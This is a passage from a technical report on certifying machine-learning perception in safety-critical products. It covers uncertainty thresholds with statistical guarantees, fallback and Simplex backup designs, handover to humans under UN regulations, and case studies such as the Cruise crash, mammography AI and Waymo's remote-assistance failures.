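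Salay and colleagues assumed that the detector misses at most 6.7 percent of the outputs, or 11 percent in crowded scenes, and that misses are independent. The chance of 14 or more misses is then at most about one in 10,000 per approach. The car makes an approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour, so the limit is 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 125 hours. But they acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 100 were like this, there could be 0.8 crashes an hour, 100 times the limit.

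The conversion that holds in general is

hazards per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × share of encounters with an uncaught failure.

Suppose the warehouse network misses people in 1 percent of pictures. If the misses are scattered at random, the network practically never misses someone in 20 consecutive pictures. If instead it recognises 99 workers out of 100 but misses the other one in every picture, then at five encounters an hour the vehicle fails to recognise somebody about once every 20 hours. A test that scores single pictures gives the same result in both cases.

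The false alarm rate also needs to be converted into how often the vehicle would brake. At 72,000 decisions an hour, a 5 percent rejection rate means 3,600 rejected pictures. If they came 20 in a row, the vehicle would stop 180 times an hour. If they were scattered, it would brake briefly about once a second. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that detections that flickered between frames made the braking oscillate in 52.4 percent of simulation runs. Requiring three uncertain pictures in a row before the vehicle brakes would suppress isolated alarms, but the vehicle would start braking 20 centimetres later. The developers have to choose and test this rule and the threshold together.

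### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Suppose the developers have 3,000 independent encounters for calibration and may miss at most one person in 500. Six misses would be exactly one in 500, so they might pick the most lenient threshold with no more than six. If the candidate thresholds are closely spaced, the true miss rate at the chosen one will exceed the limit about 60 percent of the time, because the search favours thresholds that by chance had fewer misses in these encounters than they would on average.

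*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the method that Patel and Jung used for lidar, corrects for the search over candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the developers calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit. They keep only the thresholds for which they can reject that hypothesis after allowing for the number of tests. With fixed-sequence testing at the 5 percent level, they start with the most cautious threshold and stop at the first one for which they cannot reject the hypothesis. The numbers in this table are invented.

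| Brake when "person ahead" reaches | People missed | p-value | Needless stops per shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.002 | 40 | Pass |
| 1% | 1 | 0.017 | 22 | Pass |
| 2% | 2 | 0.062 | 12 | Fail |
| 4% | 5 | Not tested | 7 | – |

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with at least 95 percent probability, every threshold that passes meets the limit. The developers may therefore choose any of these, even using the same data, and would pick 1 percent because it causes fewer stops. A Bonferroni correction for four candidates would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less and leave only the 0.5 percent threshold. The method can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on missed people and another on needless stops. If no threshold passes, the manufacturer needs a better network or another sensor.

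The guarantee covers only the listed thresholds, and only if the developers fixed their order before seeing the results. Like a conformal guarantee, it also fails when conditions change, so the developers still need separate test data, which they should use only after fixing the threshold. If they adjust the threshold in response to the test, the test data become calibration data and the developers need a new test set.

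### The case against a cautious threshold

A needless stop can hurt somebody, for example if a load topples or a vehicle behind does not brake in time. A manufacturer can account for this by estimating the harm per stop and including it in Chow's rule. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how much speed a car loses by braking for objects that do not exist, and separately how hard it would have to brake for an object it missed. On two driving datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. They present these metrics as a way to find important failures, not as a substitute for testing the whole vehicle. The harm also depends on what the vehicle does after a rejection, since slowing down may be much less dangerous than an emergency stop.

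Operator frustration is harder to put into a formula, because frustrated operators may switch the monitor off. In the example with 100,000 decisions, the monitor leaves 200 errors when it is on and 1,000 when it is off. If operators disable it for a share d of the decisions, the expected number of errors is 200 + 800d. A more lenient monitor that leaves 300 errors but that operators never disable is safer if d exceeds 12.5 percent for the stricter one. The manufacturer can make the monitor difficult to disable and log every attempt, but a warehouse that cannot move its pallets may go back to forklifts, which have their own risks.

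A single threshold can also reject scans from some groups of patients more often than others. Suppose the brain haemorrhage detector rejects 4 percent of scans from new machines and 20 percent from old ones, and a tenth of patients are scanned on old machines. The overall rejection rate is 5.6 percent, but at the poorer hospitals, which use the old machines, one in five patients waits longer for a result. A more lenient threshold for those hospitals would shorten the wait, but the detector would miss more haemorrhages. Better training data for old machines would help without increasing missed haemorrhages. The certifier should therefore see rejection rates for each group before approving a single threshold.

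These objections are serious, but they don't justify a threshold above the tolerated rate of harm. The manufacturer can't undo an injury, but it can relax a cautious threshold later, once it has used the logs to identify needless stops. If the vehicle stops too often at the threshold that safety requires, the product isn't ready for that warehouse. The argument is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, as on a motorway. There, the manufacturer has to count the harm from stopping and from continuing before it can call any threshold cautious.

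### Which numbers to read together

A monitor can score well on any single measure while the product is unsafe or useless. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor so restrictive that it warns on every input. The table compares this monitor with others on the same 100,000 decisions.

| Monitor | Errors accepted | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted | Needless stops |
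|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 200 | 95% | 0.21% | 4,200 |
| Rejects half at random | 500 | 50% | 1% | 49,500 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0% | – | 99,000 |

A certifier needs to see the residual risk, the acceptance rate and the false alarms together, both for whole encounters and per hour of operation. Dario and colleagues report similar figures for single pictures, and their results show why one number is not enough. Without a monitor, the runway network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the ordinary test pictures. With three monitors, the product accepted wrong answers on 10.5 percent of all pictures. Most of this reduction came from answering less often, since rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left wrong answers on 12.0 percent. Among the pictures that the product still accepted, 17.7 percent of the answers were wrong,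 and the monitors needlessly rejected 31.1 percent of all pictures.

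## Automatic fallback: safe states and backup controllers

Rejecting a prediction reduces risk only if the product's next action is less dangerous than acting on the prediction. So far in this report, the warehouse vehicle has braked after rejecting a prediction. Braking works in most aisles, but many products cannot stop, and sometimes the fallback itself injures someone.

### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

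A safe state is a condition of the product in which the risk is acceptable without the learned component. For the warehouse vehicle, this is usually a standstill with the brakes on. A product is fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when a part fails. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* notes that some systems can reach a safe state immediately by shutting down, while others have to keep working for a time. A car's brakes cannot shut down, but they can lose performance gradually while the driver looks for a safe place to stop.

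An aircraft in flight must land to reach a safe state. Authorities allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes on which the nearest suitable airport is three hours away on one engine. Any function the aircraft needs to stay in the air must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure at least until the product reaches a safe state.

The longer a backup must run, the more likely it is to fail while in use. Suppose that an aircraft's backup controller and the warehouse vehicle's brakes each fail once in 100,000 hours of operation. The controller then has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. The brakes have to work for only about 2 seconds, so their chance of failing in that time is about one in 180 million. The greater risk for the vehicle is that its brakes have already failed unnoticed, which a brake test at the start of each shift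 would find.

In degraded operation, the product continues with reduced capability, for example at a lower speed. The British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposes a minimum equipment list for each operating mode, naming the subsystems that must be free of faults. The warehouse vehicle might need both camera and scanner to drive at 2 metres a second, but only the scanner to drive slowly to a parking bay.

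In SAE's vocabulary for automated driving, the state a vehicle falls back to is called a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes it as a condition to which a person or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not complete the trip. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains it more simply as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. "Minimal" means the lowest risk among the available options, so the condition may not be a safe state. For example, stopping in an unlit tunnel may be the least dangerous option and still leave the car in serious danger.

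SAE's definition of fallback is also too narrow for certifying learned components. The version that Standardland's *fallback* reproduces has two triggers, leaving the specified operating domain and a system failure that affects driving. Neither applies when a network gives a high uncertainty estimate for a sleeve behind a rack, because the network has not failed and the vehicle is still inside its domain. A manufacturer who copies this definition into a specification should add high uncertainty as a third trigger.

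### From holding an answer to stopping

The mildest fallback is to hold the last valid output. If one picture arrives corrupted, the vehicle can keep the previous output for another 50 milliseconds. The held output needs an expiry time, because after 20 corrupted pictures in a row the vehicle would have driven 2 metres on outdated information. Holding is also a poor response to a picture that arrives intact but produces high uncertainty. If the last output was "clear" and a worker has just stepped out, holding it would discard the first warning of the worker's presence.

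Slowing down is often better than stopping completely. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network twice as many images per metre. A short slowdown also causes the operator little disruption, so the manufacturer can set it to trigger at a lower level of uncertainty than a full stop.

The vehicle can also switch to another sensor. If the camera lens fogs up, the laser scanner still works. But with the miss rate and the public limit assumed earlier, the vehicle could rely on the scanner alone in at most one encounter in 500. The manufacturer therefore has to cap the time spent in this mode, or slow the vehicle enough that a person the scanner misses is much less likely to be hurt.

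A more drastic step is to hand control to a conventional controller, such as a program that follows a magnetic strip in the floor at 0.5 metres a second and halts when the scanner detects anything within a metre. Engineers can trace each line of this program to a requirement, but it works only where there is a strip.

The last resort is to stop the vehicle. Machine builders distinguish between cutting the power immediately and braking under control before cutting it. Controlled braking is gentler on the load, but it relies on a working brake controller, so the vehicle must also be able to cut the power immediately. A stopped vehicle can itself be a hazard, for example in front of a fire exit.

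### How early doubt has to arise

The vehicle's stopping distance has been 1 metre so far, which assumes that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With a tall load, suppose it can brake only half as hard without toppling the load, and that it takes 0.1 seconds to detect the problem and apply the brakes. At speed v, with delay t and deceleration a, it needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.2 metres.

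If the uncertainty estimate first rises when a worker is 2 metres ahead, the vehicle hits him at about 0.6 metres a second. Braking removes two thirds of the speed, which may prevent an injury, but the manufacturer cannot count this as an avoided collision. A test should therefore count an uncertainty estimate that flags the worker only in the last 2 metres as a miss.

Waiting for three uncertain pictures in a row adds 20 centimetres to the distance needed to stop safely, and a worker walking towards the vehicle adds far more. At 1.5 metres a second, the worker covers 3.15 metres in the 2.1 seconds before the vehicle stops, so the network's uncertainty would have to arise while the worker is still 5.35 metres away. The requirement proposed earlier requires the network to detect people only within 5 metres. Extending that range would require a new test, so the simpler solution is to limit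 the laden vehicle to 1 metre a second, at which it needs 2.25 metres even if the worker keeps walking.

An uncertainty estimate can't give early warning of people the camera hasn't yet seen, such as those who step out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead. The laden vehicle therefore has to approach that corner at no more than 1.3 metres a second, whatever the network's confidence.

### An untrusted controller and a verified backup

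The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. The plane's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while the secondary controller was based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for decades.

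The switch depends on the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the backup can keep the product safe from then on. It makes a check every T seconds. The advanced controller may stay in control only if

every state that the product could reach before the next check lies in R,

whatever the advanced controller commands in the meantime. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

If the condition holds at one check, the product will still be in R at the next, so the backup can take over there if the condition fails. A product that starts in R therefore never leaves it, however badly the advanced controller behaves. This proof of safety still holds after the network is retrained, although retraining may change how often the backup takes over.

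For the laden vehicle driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at top speed, the condition is

d ≥ vT + vt + v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle. With a check every 0.05 seconds, this is 2.3 metres. If the obstacle is 2.35 metres away, the network stays in control. At the next check the distance is 2.25 metres and the switch applies the brakes, with 5 centimetres to spare.

A switch that always acted at 2.3 metres would prevent the vehicle from picking up pallets. But the required distance shrinks quickly as the vehicle slows. At 0.3 metres a second it is 9 centimetres, so the vehicle can approach a pallet at that speed without triggering the backup.

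The proof assumes that d is correct. In Sha's applications, conventional sensors measured the state of the system, such as the angle of a pendulum. In the warehouse, the uncertain part of the state is whether anyone is there. If the switch takes d from the camera network and the network misses a worker, d will be large and the switch will not act. The switch therefore needs to take d from the laser scanner or another trusted measurement. The manufacturer can add the network's uncertainty as a second trigger, which may catch a worker whom the scanner misses. The protection from this trigger is statistical, however, so the risk calculation should include its miss rate. Simplex protects much better against bad driving decisions than against image classification errors.

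Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, relate such a monitor to industrial safety standards. When the monitor detects danger, it stops the learned component or replaces its output with a safe value that engineers chose in advance. They argue that if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the learned component, the manufacturer can treat that component as not safety-related. The monitor must then meet the safety integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed. To show independence, the manufacturer has to analyse common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and failures that spread from one part to the other.

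They also consider three or more redundant learned components without an outside monitor. They suggest that a simultaneous error in all of them could count as a "safe fault", which needs no further measures, if the components fail independently. Independence is hard to accept for networks that use the same camera, because Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 or more between pairs of networks.

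### Runtime assurance in aircraft

The aviation industry calls this family of designs runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard from ASTM International, describes how to apply it. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision widened the scope to aircraft systems in general. In the standard's design, trusted parts check the inputs to an untrusted "complex function", monitor safety, switch control and carry out the recovery. An applicant can concentrate the most rigorous development work on these trusted parts, but must still work out the limits at which control switches, because they depend on the aircraft.

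Even a conventional monitor needs a link from requirements to code. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a survey for NASA by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), includes runtime monitoring tools such as Ogma, which helps engineers turn written requirements into monitoring software. The survey does not settle how much evidence is enough for a given level of hazard.

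The US Air Force has used a design of this kind since 2014 in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, where the pilot is the controller that may fail. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. By the early 2020s the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

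The developers ranked doing no harm first among their requirements, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. A system that took over too early would annoy pilots, and they might switch it off. Acting at the last moment avoids this, but leaves almost no margin for a map error or a slow response.

The saves are strong evidence that the design can work in service, but calculating its failure rate would also require knowing how many times the system should have acted and did not. The system also has an easier task than the warehouse vehicle, because mountains are mapped in advance and do not move.

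### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to clear the traffic lane with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (12 kilometres an hour). She survived with serious injuries.

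These details come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi was designed to pull over after a side impact. The software also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one side camera. Cruise had recalled all 950 of its vehicles in November 2023 to change how they respond after a crash.

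The taxi pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over can make sense because other cars may run into one that stops in a traffic lane, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars that stopped and blocked its engines. But the choice between staying put and pulling over depended on the taxi's own assessment of the crash, which was wrong. A fallback often starts when the product's information is least reliable, so it should depend on as little of that information as possible. After contact with something unknown, the default should be to stay still until a person has checked.

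The case supports a general requirement that manufacturers analyse the harm each fallback could cause in every situation that can trigger it, including situations the product has misjudged. The table contains the start of such an analysis for the warehouse vehicle.

| Fallback | Possible harm | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | A person steps out in the meantime | Expiry after one picture |
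| Brake hard | The load topples onto a worker | Lower speed with tall loads |
| Stop and stay | The vehicle blocks a fire exit | No-stopping zones on the map; a manual brake release |
| Reverse out of the aisle | The vehicle drags or runs over someone | No movement after contact until a person has checked |
| Follow the magnetic strip | The scanner misses a worker lying on the strip | A contact-sensitive bumper; very low speed |

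Some of these measures conflict. For example, a vehicle that has just hit something should stay where it is, even in a no-stopping zone. The manufacturer has to set such priorities before the software has to apply them.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two parallel versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China.

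Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the 62 parties on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. The June vote was unanimous, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country must decide how far to bring the rules into its own law, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may decline if it tells the forum why. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

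The UN calls the end point of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". If the design relies on a person to take over and nobody responds, the vehicle must reach this condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The regulation specifies when a vehicle must do so, but not how. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

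The law firm Sidley notes that the draft global text contains no quantitative performance requirements. One of its qualitative rules is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A pull-over like Cruise's would presumably violate the purpose of this rule, but the text contains no test that would have revealed the problem beforehand. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles also require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

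This approach gives an assessor grounds to ask about every fallback, because the safety case has to cover the hazards. But SAE pointed out in an April 2026 paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require an in-service report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there. An injury like the one in San Francisco should still be reportable as a crash, but a pull-over that narrowly misses a cyclist might not be, even though such near misses are the best early warning of a bad fallback.

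The drafters know the work is incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs lists British papers from September 2026 that treat the definition of the condition, its risk assessment and what the vehicle must do afterwards as open questions. The British experts also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision in the assessment chapter.

### Evidence that the fallback works

The regulation covers road vehicles only, so the warehouse certifier needs a separate list of evidence. The list should start with injected triggers, in which testers create each condition that should start the fallback. They can fog the lens, delay a picture, force the uncertainty value above its threshold or shut down the network while the vehicle is moving. These events are easy to repeat, unlike rare encounters with kneeling workers. To show with 95 percent confidence that the fallback fails at most once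 in 1,000 uses, the testers need about 3,000 triggers without a failure, which takes 50 hours at one a minute. The sample should include combinations of conditions, such as a fogged lens during a turn with a tall load.

Timing tests should measure the full distance the vehicle travels from the trigger to standstill. Testers should look for the worst case rather than the average, using the heaviest load, a wet floor, worn brakes and a fully occupied onboard computer. A laden vehicle that stops within 2.1 metres on average but needs 2.6 metres in one test out of 100 does not meet a 2.2-metre limit.

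The monitor also needs to be tested in isolation, and TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors often criticise the lack of such tests. A Simplex design allows a particularly demanding test. Its proof holds whatever the advanced controller does, so testers can replace the network with a program that always outputs "clear" with full confidence and commands top speed, then put dummies in the vehicle's path. If the vehicle hits a dummy that the scanner should have detected, then the switching condition, the backup or the claim of independence is wrong.

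Finally, the manufacturer should log every fallback activation in service. Each entry should include the trigger, the sensor data, the time and distance to standstill, where the vehicle stopped and what happened on the way. For road vehicles, a May 2026 amendment proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a recorded event. The log should also show when a backup was unavailable. Otherwise, a vehicle whose scanner has failed may drive normally for weeks, and nobody will notice that it has lost its fallback until the camera network fails to detect someone.

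The authority needs access to the original records. Cruise's early report to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash left out that the taxi had dragged a pedestrian, although the taxi's cameras had recorded what happened. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

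## Handing over to a person

The fallbacks described so far work without human help. Many manufacturers instead rely on a person, such as a driver who takes the wheel, a radiologist who reads the scan or a remote agent who answers a question from a vehicle. A handover reduces risk only if four conditions hold: the person is available, has enough time, understands the situation, and decides better than the learned component in the cases where the product rejected the component's prediction. If each condition holds in 95 percent of the handovers that meet the previous ones, all four hold in about 81 percent of handovers.

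How well a handover works depends largely on whether the product can wait for the person. The warehouse vehicle can stop before asking a supervisor whether the way is clear, so a slow answer usually only delays the vehicle. A car at motorway speed has to keep driving until the driver responds.

### The handover sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The handover has four steps:

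1. When the system detects an unexpected event that requires a handover, such as missing lane markings, it immediately issues a transition demand, a signal that the driver must take over. It also switches off any film or game on the car's built-in screens.
2. The system keeps driving, and after 4 seconds at the latest it must escalate the demand.
3. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start immediately.
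4. The car brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on. It then stays there until somebody drives it away.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come at least 524 metres before it. An unexpected obstacle may be much closer, so the regulation requires the system to brake by itself if a collision is imminent. The system must also handle failures without relying on the driver, whose main role is to continue the trip. A manufacturer who gives the driver a larger role needs evidence that drivers can perform it.

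The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, followed by a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after giving the last signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres, before the minimum risk manoeuvre starts.

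### Reaction time and control

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers from automated driving to a human driver. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers usually take much longer than the average, so a time budget based on it gives some of them too little time.

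The regulation's 10 seconds fall within the 5 to 15 seconds that most of the reviewed experiments recommend. Researchers often use 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers have poor awareness of the situation with that little time. A much longer lead time can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

A driver who has started to steer may not yet have the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers reacted after 3.12 seconds on average and needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting, and a car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 766 metres in that time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice, reacted most safely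 with 7 seconds, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. A certifier who looked only at reaction times would therefore choose 3 seconds, which is too short for the safest reactions or the best understanding.

Regulation No. 157 only partly solves this problem. A driver who takes the wheel during a transition demand gets control once the system confirms that he is attentive, for example by checking that his eyes are on the road. The system cannot confirm that he understands why it issued the demand. Once the system switches off, no other function may take over continuous steering or speed control, although emergency braking stays active. The regulation therefore gives less protection to a driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds without knowing what is ahead than to one who doesn't respond at all.

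The time budget also depends on how early the product detects a problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that requested a takeover about half a second before they left their lane, which is too late for almost any driver. Drivers differ in ability. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of a successful takeover, and a carmaker cannot test the working memory of everyone who might drive the car.

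### Mammograms that software leaves to radiologists

A radiologist has more time than a driver, so medicine offers a better test of whether people decide well on the cases software leaves to them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests.

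The study used Vara MG, a certified product that gives a prediction only when its confidence is high. It tagged 56.7 percent of the examinations as normal and 1.5 percent as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the other 42 percent. When a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to review the examination again.

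At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 women, and neither used it for the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

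These results are good evidence for combining software and radiologists, with some reservations. The study did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose which viewing software to use, and some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and the other examinations in a different one. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with statistical weights, and the result held up in several checks. The research team included Vara staff. Learning how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed will take two to three years of follow-up.

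Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination, so the study does not show that software can handle the confident cases alone. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the software group. In a calculation that removed the radiologists from all tagged examinations, the detection rate was still 16.7 percent higher than without software, and recalls fell by 15 percent.

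PRAIM also does not show that radiologists do better than the software on the 42 percent of cases it rejected, because the software gave no answers there. An earlier retrospective study that Eisemann and colleagues cite gives indirect evidence that they do, since radiologists and software combined did better than either alone. But a certifier needs a direct comparison on the rejected cases. Suppose doctors read 95 percent of all scans correctly and a device rejects 100 scans, which are probably hard for doctors too. If the device would have been right on 70 of them and the doctors are right on 65, the handover adds five errors.

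### Products that report alone or return no result

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray by itself when it is highly confident that the image is normal and leaves all other images to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' routine reports had mentioned abnormalities in only 72.3 percent of them, though the radiologists may have deliberately left out some minor findings.

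The same data are less reassuring for patients whose images ChestLink would have reported as normal, because 10 of those 130 images, or 7.7 percent, were abnormal. The share is high partly because 72 percent of all the images were abnormal. A certifier should therefore ask for the error rate among the cases the product handles alone, measured in the population it will serve.

Some devices return "image quality insufficient" instead of a diagnosis. IDx-DR, which the US FDA authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, does this when it cannot assess a photograph of the retina. The message is more useful than "uncertain" because the operator then knows to take another photograph.

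Handing cases to a person works less well when conditions in the clinic cause the system to reject images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of a Google system in Thailand. The system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images, many because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Patients then faced a trip to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph.

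### The San Francisco power cut

A person who helps many products may be available for each one on an ordinary day but for hardly any in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

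Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to traffic congestion.

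SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more serious effects in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. More than 1,500 taxis stalled, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

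At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote agents to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) had given worldwide figures two weeks earlier of about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 agents can give 140 a minute. If each vehicle needs help once every two hours, the fleet sends only 25 requests a minute. But if 1,500 vehicles in a blackout each need help after every 5 minutes of driving, the agents cannot keep up, and the average vehicle spends more than half its time waiting for an answer.

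Requests for help are likely to coincide because one cause, such as a power cut, fog or a software update, can make the whole fleet uncertain at once. A company that staffs for average demand will therefore have too few agents when requests peak. Adding agents may not be enough. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each vehicle separately.

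Waymo's main technical remedy is to give its vehicles more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also lets the software make decisions that the company previously wanted a person to check. A certifier should treat that as a change to the rejection threshold and ask for new test results. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after further gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on the Fourth of July.

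### A wrong answer from a remote agent

A quick human answer can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

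The vehicle had already chosen the safe action, and the handover reversed it. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which suggests the agent's error was not unusual. Waymo says its vehicles can reject an agent's advice, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven companies it questioned claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this vehicle followed it. All seven also refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the help is wrong.

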